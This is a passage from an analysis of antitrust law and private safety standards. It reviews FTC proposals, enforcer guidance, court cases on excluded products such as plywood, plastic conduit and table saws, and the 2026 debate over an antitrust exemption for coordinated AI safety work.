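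The second ground would have weakened design standards the most. A company would have needed to prove only that its product was equivalent in the safety or performance characteristic under dispute, regardless of price. A developer that used refusal training could have challenged a standard requiring an output filter by showing that its model was just as safe in ordinary use. In effect, the rule would have added an equivalence clause to every private product standard it covered.

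The same ground could also have defeated a performance standard. In one of the FTC's examples, a standard required school loudspeakers to reach a certain volume without distortion. A manufacturer's speakers could reach only two-thirds of that volume, but state health laws banned anything above half of it inside schools. The speakers failed the test but were equivalent in actual use. An AI developer might make a similar argument if a test penalised its translation tool for mishandling requests that the finished product would never accept.

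The third ground protected products that really were worse. In the FTC's example, a standard excluded water pipes made from a new plastic because the material could not form the usual simple joint. The manufacturer had another joint that was just as reliable but lasted 30 years instead of 50. The manufacturer could propose that the standard allow the pipe and require a label describing the problem with the joint, so that buyers could decide. In another example, only the largest firms could afford a stress test for catching weak metal beams, and a small manufacturer could propose a cheaper method.

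A standards body could defeat such a challenge by showing that the alternative would not work, that no reasonable person would buy the product, or that the product posed an unreasonable risk of injury. The last defence would matter most for AI. A label can help a buyer choose between a 30-year joint and a 50-year joint, but labelling a poorly protected model would not protect the victims of someone who used it to make a weapon. The FTC recognised that a risk could be unreasonable even when users were fully informed.

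The first ground was easier to invoke, because a company could succeed by showing that nobody had documented a good reason for a costly requirement. But the standards body could respond by pointing to a modest purpose. In a hypothetical example from the FTC, a canoeing association required a puncture-proof material that added $300 to the average canoe, and a maker of aluminium canoes showed that the material would not have prevented any of the reported drownings. The association could still win on this ground by proving that it had wanted to prevent wet equipment and inconvenience. The canoe maker would have had to use the third ground to challenge the value judgment that dry equipment was worth $300.

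The FTC also allowed standards bodies to demand an extra margin of safety where the evidence was incomplete. Its example was a requirement for steam vessels in power plants to have walls 50% thicker than those of other vessels. No study had shown the extra thickness was necessary, but earlier tests had not covered the long cycles of stress found in some power plants, and thinner vessels had failed without explanation. AI standards bodies could often use this defence, because they too would be guarding against conditions that nobody has tested well.

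On all five grounds, the standard of proof favoured the standards body in a close dispute. The complainant needed "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a knowledgeable person to reasonably reach the complainant's conclusion. But the standards body did not have to act if, on the whole record, it had substantial evidence for the opposite conclusion. If experts disagreed about whether refusal training was as safe as a filter, the filter requirement would probably have survived.

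Winning a challenge did not guarantee access to the market either. In an example about welding masks, a company showed that a limit on the curve of the transparent shield had no documented support. The standards body reconsidered the evidence and adopted a different limit, which also excluded the company's mask. This complied with the rule because the company had proved only that the old limit was unsupported, not that its own mask was equivalent.

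Congress removed the main legal basis for the proposal in 1980, when it barred the FTC from using its consumer-protection rulemaking power to regulate standards and certification. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission 16 CFR Part 457* (1983) reprints a notice on the subject from June of that year, but the agency never adopted a final rule. The ban did not cover rules based on the FTC's separate power over unfair methods of competition, but in 2024 a federal court in Texas held that this power does not let the agency issue binding rules.

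The five grounds therefore bind nobody, but a standards body could adopt them as the basis for its own appeals. The second ground would be especially useful to small AI developers if they could afford the evidence.

### Where US enforcers stand now

In 2000, the FTC and the Justice Department published guidelines on how they would judge joint projects among competitors. The guidelines did not bind courts, but companies could learn from them what enforcers would examine. The guidelines also included a safety zone for most collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. Three leading AI developers would probably have exceeded that limit together.

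The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026, the agencies jointly asked for public comments on guidance for collaborations. The issue was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel whether AI safety cooperation fit existing law or needed clearer guidance from the agencies.

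In June 2025, Deputy Assistant Attorney General Dina Kallay gave a more specific warning about standards. According to a client note from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, *DOJ Antitrust Division Warns About “Product-Fixing” Risk* (2025), she said the Justice Department was "watching closely" for product-fixing, in which competitors agree on the features of their products instead of their prices. She said this could happen anywhere from an informal industry group to an established standards body, and that companies might try to disguise it as standard-setting.

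Kallay accepted that standard-setting can help competition and gave three conditions for doing it properly. Companies must remain free to make products that do not follow the standard. The process must balance different interests so that a few participants cannot dominate it, and it must follow established procedures that the public can see.

The worry behind these conditions applies more to design standards, although none of the conditions concerns the form of the standard. Competitors that agree to use the same filter have agreed on a product feature. If they agree only on a maximum rate of harmful answers, they can still compete to find a better method or achieve a lower rate. A performance standard would raise the same worry if it limited quality, for example by capping how capable a new model could be.

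Kallay's condition that companies remain free to ignore the standard is a problem for AI safety, because one reckless developer might cause the accident that a safety standard is meant to prevent. A standard for plugs can be useful even if a few companies ignore it. The planned AI standards authority could publish test results and let customers decide what to buy, which would leave companies free to ignore the standard. If its members promised to follow its rules and accept penalties for breaking them, the arrangement would fail Kallay's condition.

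Failing to meet Kallay's conditions would not automatically make the arrangement illegal. Kallay set them out in a speech, which does not bind courts, and Cleary Gottlieb describes the case law on product-fixing as relatively sparse. Courts have condemned without a full inquiry an agreement among macaroni makers to use an inferior wheat blend, but a California court declined to do the same with an alleged agreement among German carmakers on technical solutions. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a dentists' rule that probably met none of Kallay's conditions, before finding it unlawful. An AI standards body that ignored the conditions would therefore take on more legal risk, but a court would probably still hear its safety arguments.

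The European Commission takes a similar view in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. It normally considers that a standard does not restrict competition if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and access to the standard is available on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

### The dispute over an exemption for AI safety

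Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies, seeking more than guidance, approached Congress and federal regulators in 2026 about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in AI development. The term "moat-digging" in the headline suggests that the administration saw the request as a way to protect the leading companies from competition.

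Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported on 15 September that FTC chair Ferguson had said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while also lobbying for new regulations. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, whose chief executive had asked the week before for permission to coordinate a slower pace with rivals. Together, the two requests could disadvantage smaller firms, because regulation could raise the cost of entering the market while an exemption would let established companies agree on how hard to compete within it.

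Some senators were more receptive. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that they had tried to attach an exemption to defence legislation. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, an article on a small news site, describes a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff put forward in July to create a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. Such an exemption could let one company warn another about a new way around its safeguards, but wouldn't necessarily let them agree on a common pass mark.

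The companies have a reasonable case for wanting more certainty. An agreement to slow development could look like an agreement to limit output, which courts may condemn *per se*. A private plaintiff could demand triple damages whatever federal enforcers thought of it, and one lawsuit already alleges a slowdown pact. Companies can ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed project, but the letter does not prevent private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

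The case for an exemption is weaker for safety standards than for a slowdown. Miller points to several existing routes for joint safety work, which vary in protection and oversight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began cooperating before they had an exemption. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported on 16 September that they had been working together for several weeks, according to OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane. Even Hanley and Rao, who oppose the exemption, propose a way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead.

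If an antitrust exemption covered only the exchange of information about threats, a smaller developer excluded by a joint standard could still bring an antitrust claim and propose a less restrictive alternative. If the exemption covered safety standards as a whole, the developer could lose that claim even if its model was as safe as models that complied. Congress could reduce this harm by limiting the exemption to performance standards, or by requiring every exempt standard to accept alternative methods that work equally well.

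## What have courts done when a standard excluded a product that worked?

A company whose product works but fails a joint standard can sue those behind the standard under the Sherman Act, unless Congress grants an exemption. Companies have brought such cases since at least the 1960s, and some have won. The outcomes have depended mostly on how the competitors and standards bodies behaved. In the best-known cases, no court ruled for the excluded company on the grounds that the standard prescribed a design instead of a result, although one court had a good opportunity to do so in a dispute about plywood.

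### Plywood with too few layers

The plaintiff in *Structural Laminates, Inc. v. Douglas Fir Plywood Ass'n* (1966), a case in Oregon's federal district court, finished building a plywood mill in late 1957. It planned to make half-inch sheathing, the panels that cover a building's frame, by gluing together three sheets of wood, each a sixth of an inch thick. Other mills usually used five sheets, each a tenth of an inch thick.

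The US Department of Commerce published the plywood standard, but the Douglas Fir Plywood Association drafted it and persuaded the industry to accept it. The association's members made 82% to 89% of American softwood plywood. The standard was not legally binding by itself, but most state and local building codes required construction plywood to meet it. Certified sheathing also sold for about $6 more per thousand square feet.

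The standard included performance tests, but a footnote to one of its tables also required at least five layers, or plies, in a half-inch panel. The company argued that three-ply panels complied if they passed the tests. The court disagreed, partly because the trade generally understood the footnote to exclude three-ply panels.

The panels passed the standard's performance tests, and an outside agency that tested them over a long period found the gluing satisfactory. In the summer of 1959, the association tested a batch for separation of the layers, and every panel passed.

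By then, the association had told one prospective buyer that the panels did not comply, which ended a sale of about 830,000 square feet. It had also sponsored an amendment, effective May 1959, that required an independent agency to certify compliance. The company had certified its own panels until then, and no independent agency would certify them. The company said its business was finished by November 1960.

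In 1961 and 1962, the association's staff ran 353 tests over 14 months and then recommended three-ply panels. The standard allowed them in 1963, although the court found that the technology had not changed substantially since 1958.

The association still won. The court held that "in the absence of a bad purpose", mistakes in writing or maintaining a standard do not create antitrust liability. Thick sheets had been hard to glue in the 1940s, and their bad reputation had lasted. In 1958 and 1959 only one mill was making three-ply panels, and it used an unusual dryer, so its success did not prove that other mills could make good ones. Some of the association's members had a financial reason to oppose the panels, because they produced large quantities of the thin sheets used in five-ply sheathing, but the court refused to assume that the association shared their motive.

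The worry about other mills mattered only because the standard approved products by type of construction. Approving a type meant approving it for every manufacturer, including those that might make it badly. If the association had relied on testing each mill's panels, it could have approved this company's product without relying on other mills to dry theirs properly. The court did not consider that alternative.

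However, in the company's own tests, five-ply panels were 90% stronger than three-ply panels in one direction, while three-ply panels were 50% stronger in the other. Builders therefore had to be more careful to lay three-ply panels the right way round. A performance standard that required high strength in both directions could also have excluded three-ply panels.

The court also found that the company had not proved that the association caused its losses. Changing the standard required the industry's agreement, which would probably have taken until after November 1960 even if the association had helped. This reasoning makes it harder to sue a slow standards body, because the slower its process, the harder it is to prove that prompt action would have saved the plaintiff.

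The ruling was more useful to outsiders on access to testing. The court concluded that the association, which did nearly all the softwood plywood testing in the country, had to offer the company testing at a reasonable cost. The association had offered to test for $775 a month or 35 cents per thousand square feet, whichever was greater. A mill making less than about 2.2 million square feet a month would therefore have paid more per foot than a larger one, but the company did not prove that the price was unreasonable. An AI standards body that controlled the only accepted evaluation might face a similar duty to outsiders.

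### Competitors who controlled the decision

A manufacturer of plastic electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors, had better evidence of misconduct. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court described how steel companies kept this product out of the National Electrical Code. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes the code, and many state and local governments adopt it with little or no change. The code also contained performance requirements, but it approved conduit by material and listed steel but not plastic, so it worked as a design standard for this product.

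One of the association's expert panels approved a proposal to add plastic. The proposal then needed a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people, including the wife of a sales director, to join the association and vote against it. The steel companies paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses, and their group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell people when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all the recruits voted, the other members favoured plastic by 390 to 164.

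The steel companies also had a genuine safety argument. In *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*, the 1987 appeal decision in the same dispute, the court quoted the trial judge's instruction to the jury that there was a scientific basis for concern about toxic fumes from the plastic. The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. Despite that belief, the jury found that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade, and it awarded $3.8 million in damages before tripling.

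The Supreme Court decided only whether Allied was immune from the suit. Companies that lobby a government to restrict their competitors are generally immune from antitrust liability, even if their motives are selfish. Allied argued that packing the meeting was a form of lobbying because so many governments would adopt the result. The Court held that this immunity doesn't protect a company that helps make a private body's decision when it has a financial interest in the outcome, at least for harm the standard causes in the market apart from its adoption by governments. A developer could lobby Congress to require its own output filter and remain immune, but it could face a lawsuit if it filled a standards committee with people who would vote for the filter.

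The jury also found that Allied had not used the least restrictive means of expressing its opposition. That finding concerned the packed meeting, so nobody had to decide whether the code should have limited toxic fumes instead of listing materials. The association later approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in the 1984 code and for all buildings in the 1987 code. The 1984 rule was a narrower response to the fear of fumes in high-rise fires than excluding plastic from every building.

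Competitors can also misuse a performance standard, as *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows. The society's boiler code, which 46 states had adopted, required a device that automatically cut off the fuel when the water fell to a certain level. Without one, a boiler can overheat or explode. The rule was close to a performance standard because it specified the result but not the mechanism. Hydrolevel sold a cutoff device with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, which had dominated the market for decades.

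John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped write a letter asking whether a device with a time delay complied, and worded it to get a negative answer. The society's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. The reply went out on the society's stationery over a staff member's signature, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code.

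Hydrolevel demanded a correction. By the time its complaint reached the subcommittee, James was its chairman, and the subcommittee voted to confirm part of the original reply. Hydrolevel later sued, but before the trial it sold for salvage value everything it owned except the lawsuit.

The Supreme Court held the society liable even if it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it, because Hardin appeared to speak for the society when he answered the letter. If a standards body were liable only for actions it had approved, it would have a reason not to supervise its volunteers. But the justices noted that nobody was challenging a good-faith interpretation reasonably based on health or safety. A committee that honestly concluded that the delay was dangerous would have had a much better defence.

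An AI standard could lead to a similar dispute. Suppose it forbids models to give users instructions for making a weapon, and one developer's filter checks each answer as it appears and cuts off such instructions after a few words. A committee would have to decide whether those few words break the rule. If the committee's chair worked for a developer that checked answers before showing them, that developer could use the interpretation to exclude a cheaper method without changing the standard. An independent panel that published its reasons would reduce this risk more than redrafting the rule.

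### Equal treatment and buyers' freedom

In *Eliason Corporation v. National Sanitation Foundation* (1980), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard a challenge to a nonprofit that wrote hygiene standards and tested products against them. The disputed design rules required equipment to have rounded corners and barred makers from using galvanised steel. Eliason, which made walk-in refrigerators and freezers, learned early that its equipment would need changes, so it withdrew its application and got a refund. It then claimed that the foundation's seal and published lists of approved products amounted to a boycott of manufacturers without approval.

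The court held that a company in Eliason's position must prove either that the standards body denied approval on a discriminatory basis or that the conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable". Eliason proved neither. Nearly all the participating manufacturers had to change their designs to comply, the foundation was independent of Eliason's competitors, and it revised its standards regularly. A common standard also helped manufacturers sell in many states without redesigning their products for each one.

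*Eliason* offers only limited support for design standards, because the company challenged the testing, seals and lists but did not claim that the standards themselves were unreasonable. The court therefore did not have to consider whether a test of how easily a refrigerator could be cleaned would have worked as well as a rule about corners. In a footnote, the Sixth Circuit left open whether a standard's content could be so unreasonable that its net effect would injure competition.

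A standard that requires every AI developer to install the same filter doesn't openly discriminate, even though it costs some developers far more than others. An excluded developer would therefore probably need to prove that the requirement was unreasonable as well as expensive.

Two appeals courts ruled for standards bodies in 1988. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute*, a manufacturer complained that the oil industry's association had delayed approval of its new sucker rod, part of the equipment that pumps oil from a well. The court held that an association that evaluates products without forcing anyone to follow its advice does not break the law merely by withholding approval. Oil companies could still buy the rod if they thought the association was wrong.

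Clamp-All sold a coupling for cast-iron pipes that differed from the one in the pipe manufacturers' standard, and it sued the manufacturers' institute in *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute*. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, accepted that a common specification could save buyers and sellers money by providing information and making parts interchangeable. Clamp-All lost because it had not shown that the standard unreasonably restrained trade. Breyer's reasoning suits standards for parts that must fit together, such as pipes and couplings, better than standards for AI safety filters, because one model's filter usually doesn't have to fit another's.

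Buyers had less freedom in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), which also reached the Supreme Court. The American Gas Association tested gas burners for safety, usefulness and durability, and gave a seal to those that passed. These criteria concern results, so the programme was, at least on its face, a performance standard. Radiant Burners twice submitted a ceramic burner and failed to get the seal. It alleged that the tests were not objective, that competing manufacturers influenced them, and that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones.

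The company also alleged that the association and its gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. A trial judge dismissed the case, and an appeals court agreed because the company had not alleged harm to the public at large. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. It reasoned that customers could not use the burner without gas, and that a conspiracy to refuse the gas was a kind of restraint the Sherman Act forbade even without further proof of public harm. The Court ruled only on the complaint, so it did not decide whether the tests were biased or whether the burner was as good as its maker claimed.

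Courts have since narrowed the automatic rule against boycotts, but the difference between advising buyers and cutting them off still matters. The Supreme Court noted in a footnote in *Allied Tube* that joint efforts to enforce a private standard face more rigorous scrutiny than an agreement on what the standard should be. For AI, the closest parallel to withholding gas would be an agreement among cloud companies not to run any model that lacked a standards body's seal. A cloud company that independently made the same decision would not be party to an agreement.

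The association in *Structural Laminates* won even though builders in many places could not legally use uncertified plywood, so freedom to ignore the standard does not explain every result. Governments had made those rules, whereas the companies in *Radiant Burners* had allegedly imposed the restriction themselves.

### Does the form of a standard matter in court?

These five cases show how little the form of the rule predicts the result.

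| Case | What kept the product out | Form of the rule | Result for the excluded company |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Structural Laminates* | Minimum of five plies | Design | Lost |
| *Allied Tube* | List of approved materials | Design | Won |
| *Eliason* | Rules on corners and steel | Design | Lost |
| *Hydrolevel* | Biased reading of a fuel cutoff rule | Mostly performance | Won |
| *Radiant Burners* | Failure to pass the association's tests | Performance, at least on its face | Could proceed with its case |

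The excluded companies did better against performance standards than against design standards, but five cases are too few to support a rule. Misconduct explains the results better, since the companies that won or survived could point to a packed vote, a secretly arranged interpretation or a refusal to supply customers.

None of these rulings requires a standards body to choose a performance standard. The Sherman Act does not give an excluded company the automatic right to prove equivalence that the FTC proposed in 1978. A needless design rule can still be useful evidence when the company proposes a less restrictive alternative. The plywood company's proposal could have been unusually simple, because the standard already contained performance tests and the association would only have had to remove the minimum number of plies. The association might have replied that the tests did not show which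 way a builder would lay the panel. The company could then have proposed stamping the right direction on each panel.

A design rule can also help prove a bad purpose, but usually not by itself. In *Structural Laminates*, the members' financial motives were not enough. The company would have had a stronger case if the association had finished its 353 tests in 1958 and still kept the ply rule, because the claim of an honest mistake would then have been hard to believe. Likewise, a court would be more suspicious of an AI standards body that required a particular filter after seeing good evidence that refusal training worked just as well, especially if the people who voted for the filter also sold it.

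Even a winning plaintiff may get its remedy too late. Eleven years passed between the letter about Hydrolevel's device and the Supreme Court's decision. The plastic conduit manufacturer waited eight years after the vote for its decision, and by then the code had approved its product. An AI developer whose model may be out of date within a year can't rely on a judgment to protect its sales. The threat of triple damages may do more good than a judgment because it can influence the committee while the standard is still being drafted.

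### When safety is an argument against competition

The Supreme Court limited the use of safety as an antitrust defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a prospective client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would push engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the prediction was right. Under the rule of reason, a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The Court also refused an exception for dangerous goods and services, because so many products carry risks that the exception would largely repeal the Sherman Act.

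Competitors can still write safety standards. In *Allied Tube*, the Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition when they are based on objective expert judgment and the process prevents members with a stake in the outcome from biasing it. A rule about fumes from conduit may help buyers choose, whereas the engineers' rule kept clients from comparing prices when they most needed to.

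Agreements among AI companies could fall on either side of this line. If the companies agree on a test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, they can argue that the results help customers and that developers will compete to pass it. If they agree not to release more capable models for a year on the grounds that racing makes everyone careless, their argument is close to the engineers'. Racing may well make AI developers careless, but under *Professional Engineers*, Congress decides whether to restrict competition for that reason. A performance standard could raise the same problem if its drafters tried to delay releases by choosing a pass mark that they knew no new model could reach for a year.

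### Hovenkamp's case for a standards body

In September 2026, Herbert Hovenkamp, a law professor whose antitrust treatise the Supreme Court cited in *Allied Tube*, applied these cases to AI in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*. He argues that a properly designed standards body would be better than a private agreement to restrain AI innovation. Companies that agree to slow down are still trying to maximise their profits, so he expects them to choose much less innovation than is best for society. He also doubts that courts would accept such an agreement, although he allows that a sufficiently powerful threat might change their minds.

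Hovenkamp considers the other options inadequate too. He argues that legislation is slow and gives too many interest groups a say. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, believes existing law can deal with dangerous AI products, but Hovenkamp objects that this enforcement would come after the harm. If enforcing existing law were enough, he argues, it would be hard to explain why so many organisations write safety standards in advance for buildings, electrical products and medical devices.

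Courts would usually judge a standards body under the rule of reason, and Hovenkamp writes that they nearly always approve reasonable standard-setting processes. He treats *Eliason* as the leading decision and describes the foundation's rules as objectively reasonable construction requirements, so on his account a standards body doesn't have to use performance standards. He uses *Allied Tube* and *Hydrolevel* to show what happens when competitors corrupt the process.

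His comparison is persuasive about the legal risk, but it depends heavily on who runs the body. The foundation in *Eliason* was independent of the manufacturers whose products it tested. The Fire Protection Association had members from industry, labour, universities, insurance, medicine, firefighting and government, and steel companies still packed its meeting. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google controlled the new body, they would choose how much innovation to allow, which could reproduce the problem Hovenkamp sees in a private agreement.

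Hovenkamp also suggests that members of a standards body may agree not to deploy or use a product that the body has identified as unsafe. Such an agreement would make the standard more effective, but it is the kind of joint enforcement that the Supreme Court said deserves more rigorous scrutiny. Members would face less legal risk if each decided for itself whether to deploy the product.

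## How can a performance standard shut out rivals too?

Whoever writes a performance standard has to choose its pass mark, unit of measurement and test. Any of these choices can keep out a safe product, even if nobody packs a meeting or deliberately misinterprets the standard. Coglianese and colleagues cite Stephen Breyer's observation, made years before he decided *Clamp-All*, that regulators sometimes write performance requirements that only one design of machine can meet.

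### A pass mark that depends on patents

About 30,000 Americans went to emergency departments with table saw blade injuries in 2021. In *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed that a spinning blade could cut no more than 3.5 mm into a test probe, standing in for a finger, that approached it at one metre per second. The proposed rule did not specify a mechanism, but in practice every saw would have needed a system that detects flesh and stops or withdraws the blade within milliseconds.

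The proceeding began with a 2003 petition from Stephen Gass and others associated with SawStop, which makes such saws. SawStop's system brakes the blade, and the blade's momentum then pulls it below the table. Bosch sold a saw that used an explosive charge to withdraw the blade. CPSC staff tested each saw 11 times. SawStop's blade cut between 1.5 and 2.8 mm into the probe and Bosch's between 1.8 and 2.5 mm, so both saws passed comfortably.

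A slightly stricter limit could have determined which company stayed in the market. With a limit of 2.6 mm, Bosch would have passed all 11 tests and SawStop would have failed three. CPSC avoided choosing between them by deriving its limit from injuries. Underwriters Laboratories had identified 4 mm as the depth beyond which cuts need more serious treatment. CPSC subtracted 0.5 mm for the outer layer of skin, because the probe represents the flesh beneath it, and arrived at 3.5 mm. Drafters can't easily tailor such a limit to one firm's product, and competitors can check the reasoning. But the method requires knowing how much exposure causes how much harm, and AI has no equivalent of the 4 mm threshold.

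Patents kept Bosch out of the US market instead. In January 2017, the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing and selling its saw because the saw infringed two SawStop patents. The companies settled in 2018 on secret terms, but Feldman (2023), a CPSC commissioner writing to SawStop and its parent company, noted that Bosch had no plans to bring the technology back to the United States. By 2023, the only other competing system CPSC had found was Felder's, which uses electromagnets to withdraw the blade. Felder's saw with this system cost more than $25,000, while the cheapest ordinary table saws cost less than $150.

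CPSC expected the price of the cheapest saws to more than double, to $400 or more. Its economists thought most manufacturers would license the technology but some, especially smaller ones, would probably leave the market. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small businesses within the federal government, predicted that most or all small manufacturers would leave. The rule never took effect, so neither forecast was tested.

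Patent licensing is the obvious remedy, but CPSC had no power to license patents or control prices. Opponents of the rule argued that SawStop could demand any terms it liked or refuse a licence, according to Woodshop News' *SawStop offers patent as CPSC considers rule*. Feldman asked the company to commit to fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms before the commission decided. In 2019, the North American head of SawStop's parent company had declined to work out a licensing structure while the effort still looked futile.

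In February 2024, SawStop (2024) promised to give up one important patent on the day a rule took effect. Its chief executive said opponents had called it their main obstacle. Three months later, the company sued Felder over three other patents. Feldman and Dziak (2024), in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, concluded that SawStop was acting as a gatekeeper and that the rule would cost consumers substantially more than the commission had been led to believe. The lawsuit doesn't prove that Felder infringed, but SawStop has more than 100 patents, and a competitor can't safely design a product by relying on a promise that covers only one of them.

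A useful commitment would cover every patent the company owns that a competitor might need to pass the test, and would bind the company before the regulator adopts the rule. It still would not cover patents owned by others. A reasonable royalty on each saw would also raise competitors' variable costs, as in Salop and Scheffman's model.

CPSC proposed to give manufacturers 36 months to comply, instead of the usual maximum of 180 days, and argued that an open performance standard would encourage new systems. Felder's invention, which CPSC learned of only after publishing an earlier proposal in 2017, supports that argument, but the lawsuit against Felder weakens it. Two SawStop patents had also expired by 2023, so a delay can help competitors even if they invent nothing.

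The Small Business Administration's advocates had suggested letting manufacturers keep selling ordinary saws as long as they also sold one with the safety system. Buyers could then have chosen a cheaper saw, but without the added protection. A small manufacturer would still have had to develop or license the system for at least one saw.

CPSC announced in August 2025 that it was abandoning the rule. Its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* said that rules which reduce competition without reasonably advancing safety were no longer priorities. According to the Federal Register (2025), the formal withdrawal took effect on 29 September, and any future attempt at a rule will need a new proposal.

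The FTC's chair supported the withdrawal. In a letter giving his own views, Ferguson (2025) described the rule as an attempt by the "sole patent holder" to eliminate competition. That description overlooks Felder's system. The National Consumers League, an advocacy group, replied that the rule was technology neutral (Adams, *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*). The rule's text was neutral, but SawStop's patents made it doubtful that competitors could take advantage of that. CPSC had estimated that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs by at least $1.28 billion a year. If that estimate was even roughly right, the withdrawal protected competition but allowed many injuries that the rule would have prevented.

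An AI standard could create the same problem without patents. Suppose a pass mark is so strict that only a filter trained on a restricted collection of dangerous biology questions can reach it. The standard would not name a technique, but the owner of the collection could decide which competitors could comply.

### A measure that only one method can satisfy

The rules for new American coal plants show how a standard's unit of measurement can matter more than its limit. A 1971 rule let a new plant emit up to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in its fuel. A power company could comply by burning low-sulphur coal, much of it from the West, or by installing a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust.

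The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act also required new plants to cut emissions by a percentage of what their coal would have produced untreated. In 1979 the Environmental Protection Agency set that percentage at 90%, or 70% for plants that emitted less than 0.6 pounds after treatment. Washing the coal counted towards the reduction but could not normally remove 70% of the sulphur, so almost any new coal plant needed a scrubber.

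Suppose one plant burned dirty coal that would produce 8 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu and used a scrubber to remove 90% of it. It would emit 0.8 pounds and comply. A second plant burning clean coal without a scrubber could also emit 0.8 pounds, but it would break the rule because it had removed none of its sulphur dioxide.

Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler call the law a "Multibillion-Dollar Bail-Out for High-Sulfur Coal Producers" in the subtitle of their political history, *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). Eastern coal interests, threatened by cleaner western coal, ended up on the same side as environmental groups that wanted scrubbers. A power company that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for low-sulphur coal from far away. The rule took away much of the western mines' advantage, even though it didn't mention where coal came from.

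The environmental groups' argument had merit, because a scrubber reduces emissions even from clean coal. But Congress could have set a lower emissions limit instead and let each company choose its coal and equipment. Ackerman and Hassler also warned that expensive requirements for new plants would encourage companies to keep older, dirtier ones running. Congress dropped the percentage requirement in 1990, when it created a national cap on sulphur dioxide with tradable permits.

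An AI standard could repeat the mistake by requiring safeguards to block 90% of the harmful answers that a model would otherwise give. Suppose one developer's unprotected model gives 100 harmful answers per thousand hostile requests, and a filter cuts this to 10, so the developer passes. Another developer removes dangerous material from the training data, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did, and its model gives only five harmful answers without a filter. The second developer fails because it has no reduction to measure, even though its model gives half as many harmful answers as the first developer's filtered model.

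Regulators can remedy this by measuring the finished product against a fixed limit. They can also leave the test method open, as CPSC did for table saws. Its staff used an electrically conductive probe, which suited saws that detect the body's electrical properties. But a manufacturer with another kind of sensor could have used a different probe, as long as it accurately measured the cut.

This freedom lets firms choose a flattering test. Bosch warned that the word "radial" in the 2017 proposal would let manufacturers bring the probe in at an angle that produced a shallower cut. CPSC removed the word and specified the direction of approach. An equivalent AI standard would let developers choose their testing software but specify the kinds of hostile request and the number of attempts.

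Official advice can narrow the choice of methods that a performance standard leaves open. Coglianese and colleagues note that governments and trade associations sometimes write non-binding codes of practice for firms that can't work out how to comply, and that these codes can in effect become design standards. A small AI developer might welcome a method that the regulator had already accepted. But if customers then refused to buy from anyone who used a different method, the performance standard would exclude much the same firms as a design standard.

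### The cost of proving that a product passes

A performance standard can shut out a firm with a safe product if the firm can't afford to prove that the product is safe. In an FTC example reprinted by Rawie, a standards body required a stress test for every metal beam because about 2% were failing in use. The very largest sellers already owned the test equipment. Smaller sellers would have had to buy it and spread the cost over fewer beams.

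The FTC gave two less restrictive alternatives. Sellers could repeat the existing test at shorter intervals, if that reduced failures as effectively, or they could keep the old method and disclose its disadvantage. An AI standard could adapt the first alternative by accepting frequent automated tests in place of one expensive trial with human experts, if the cheaper tests found the same problems.

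Table saws provide figures for a similar fixed cost, though for redesign rather than testing. CPSC estimated that manufacturers would spend $100,000 to $700,000 to redesign and retool each model, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *CPSC seeks comments on its proposed safety standard addressing blade contact injuries* (2023). One company with annual revenue of $20 million to $40 million told CPSC's researchers that table saws made up about 5% of its sales, or $1 million to $2 million. Redesigning a single model could therefore cost it 5% to 70% of a year's saw revenue. A company in that position might sensibly stop making saws even if it could license the technology for free.

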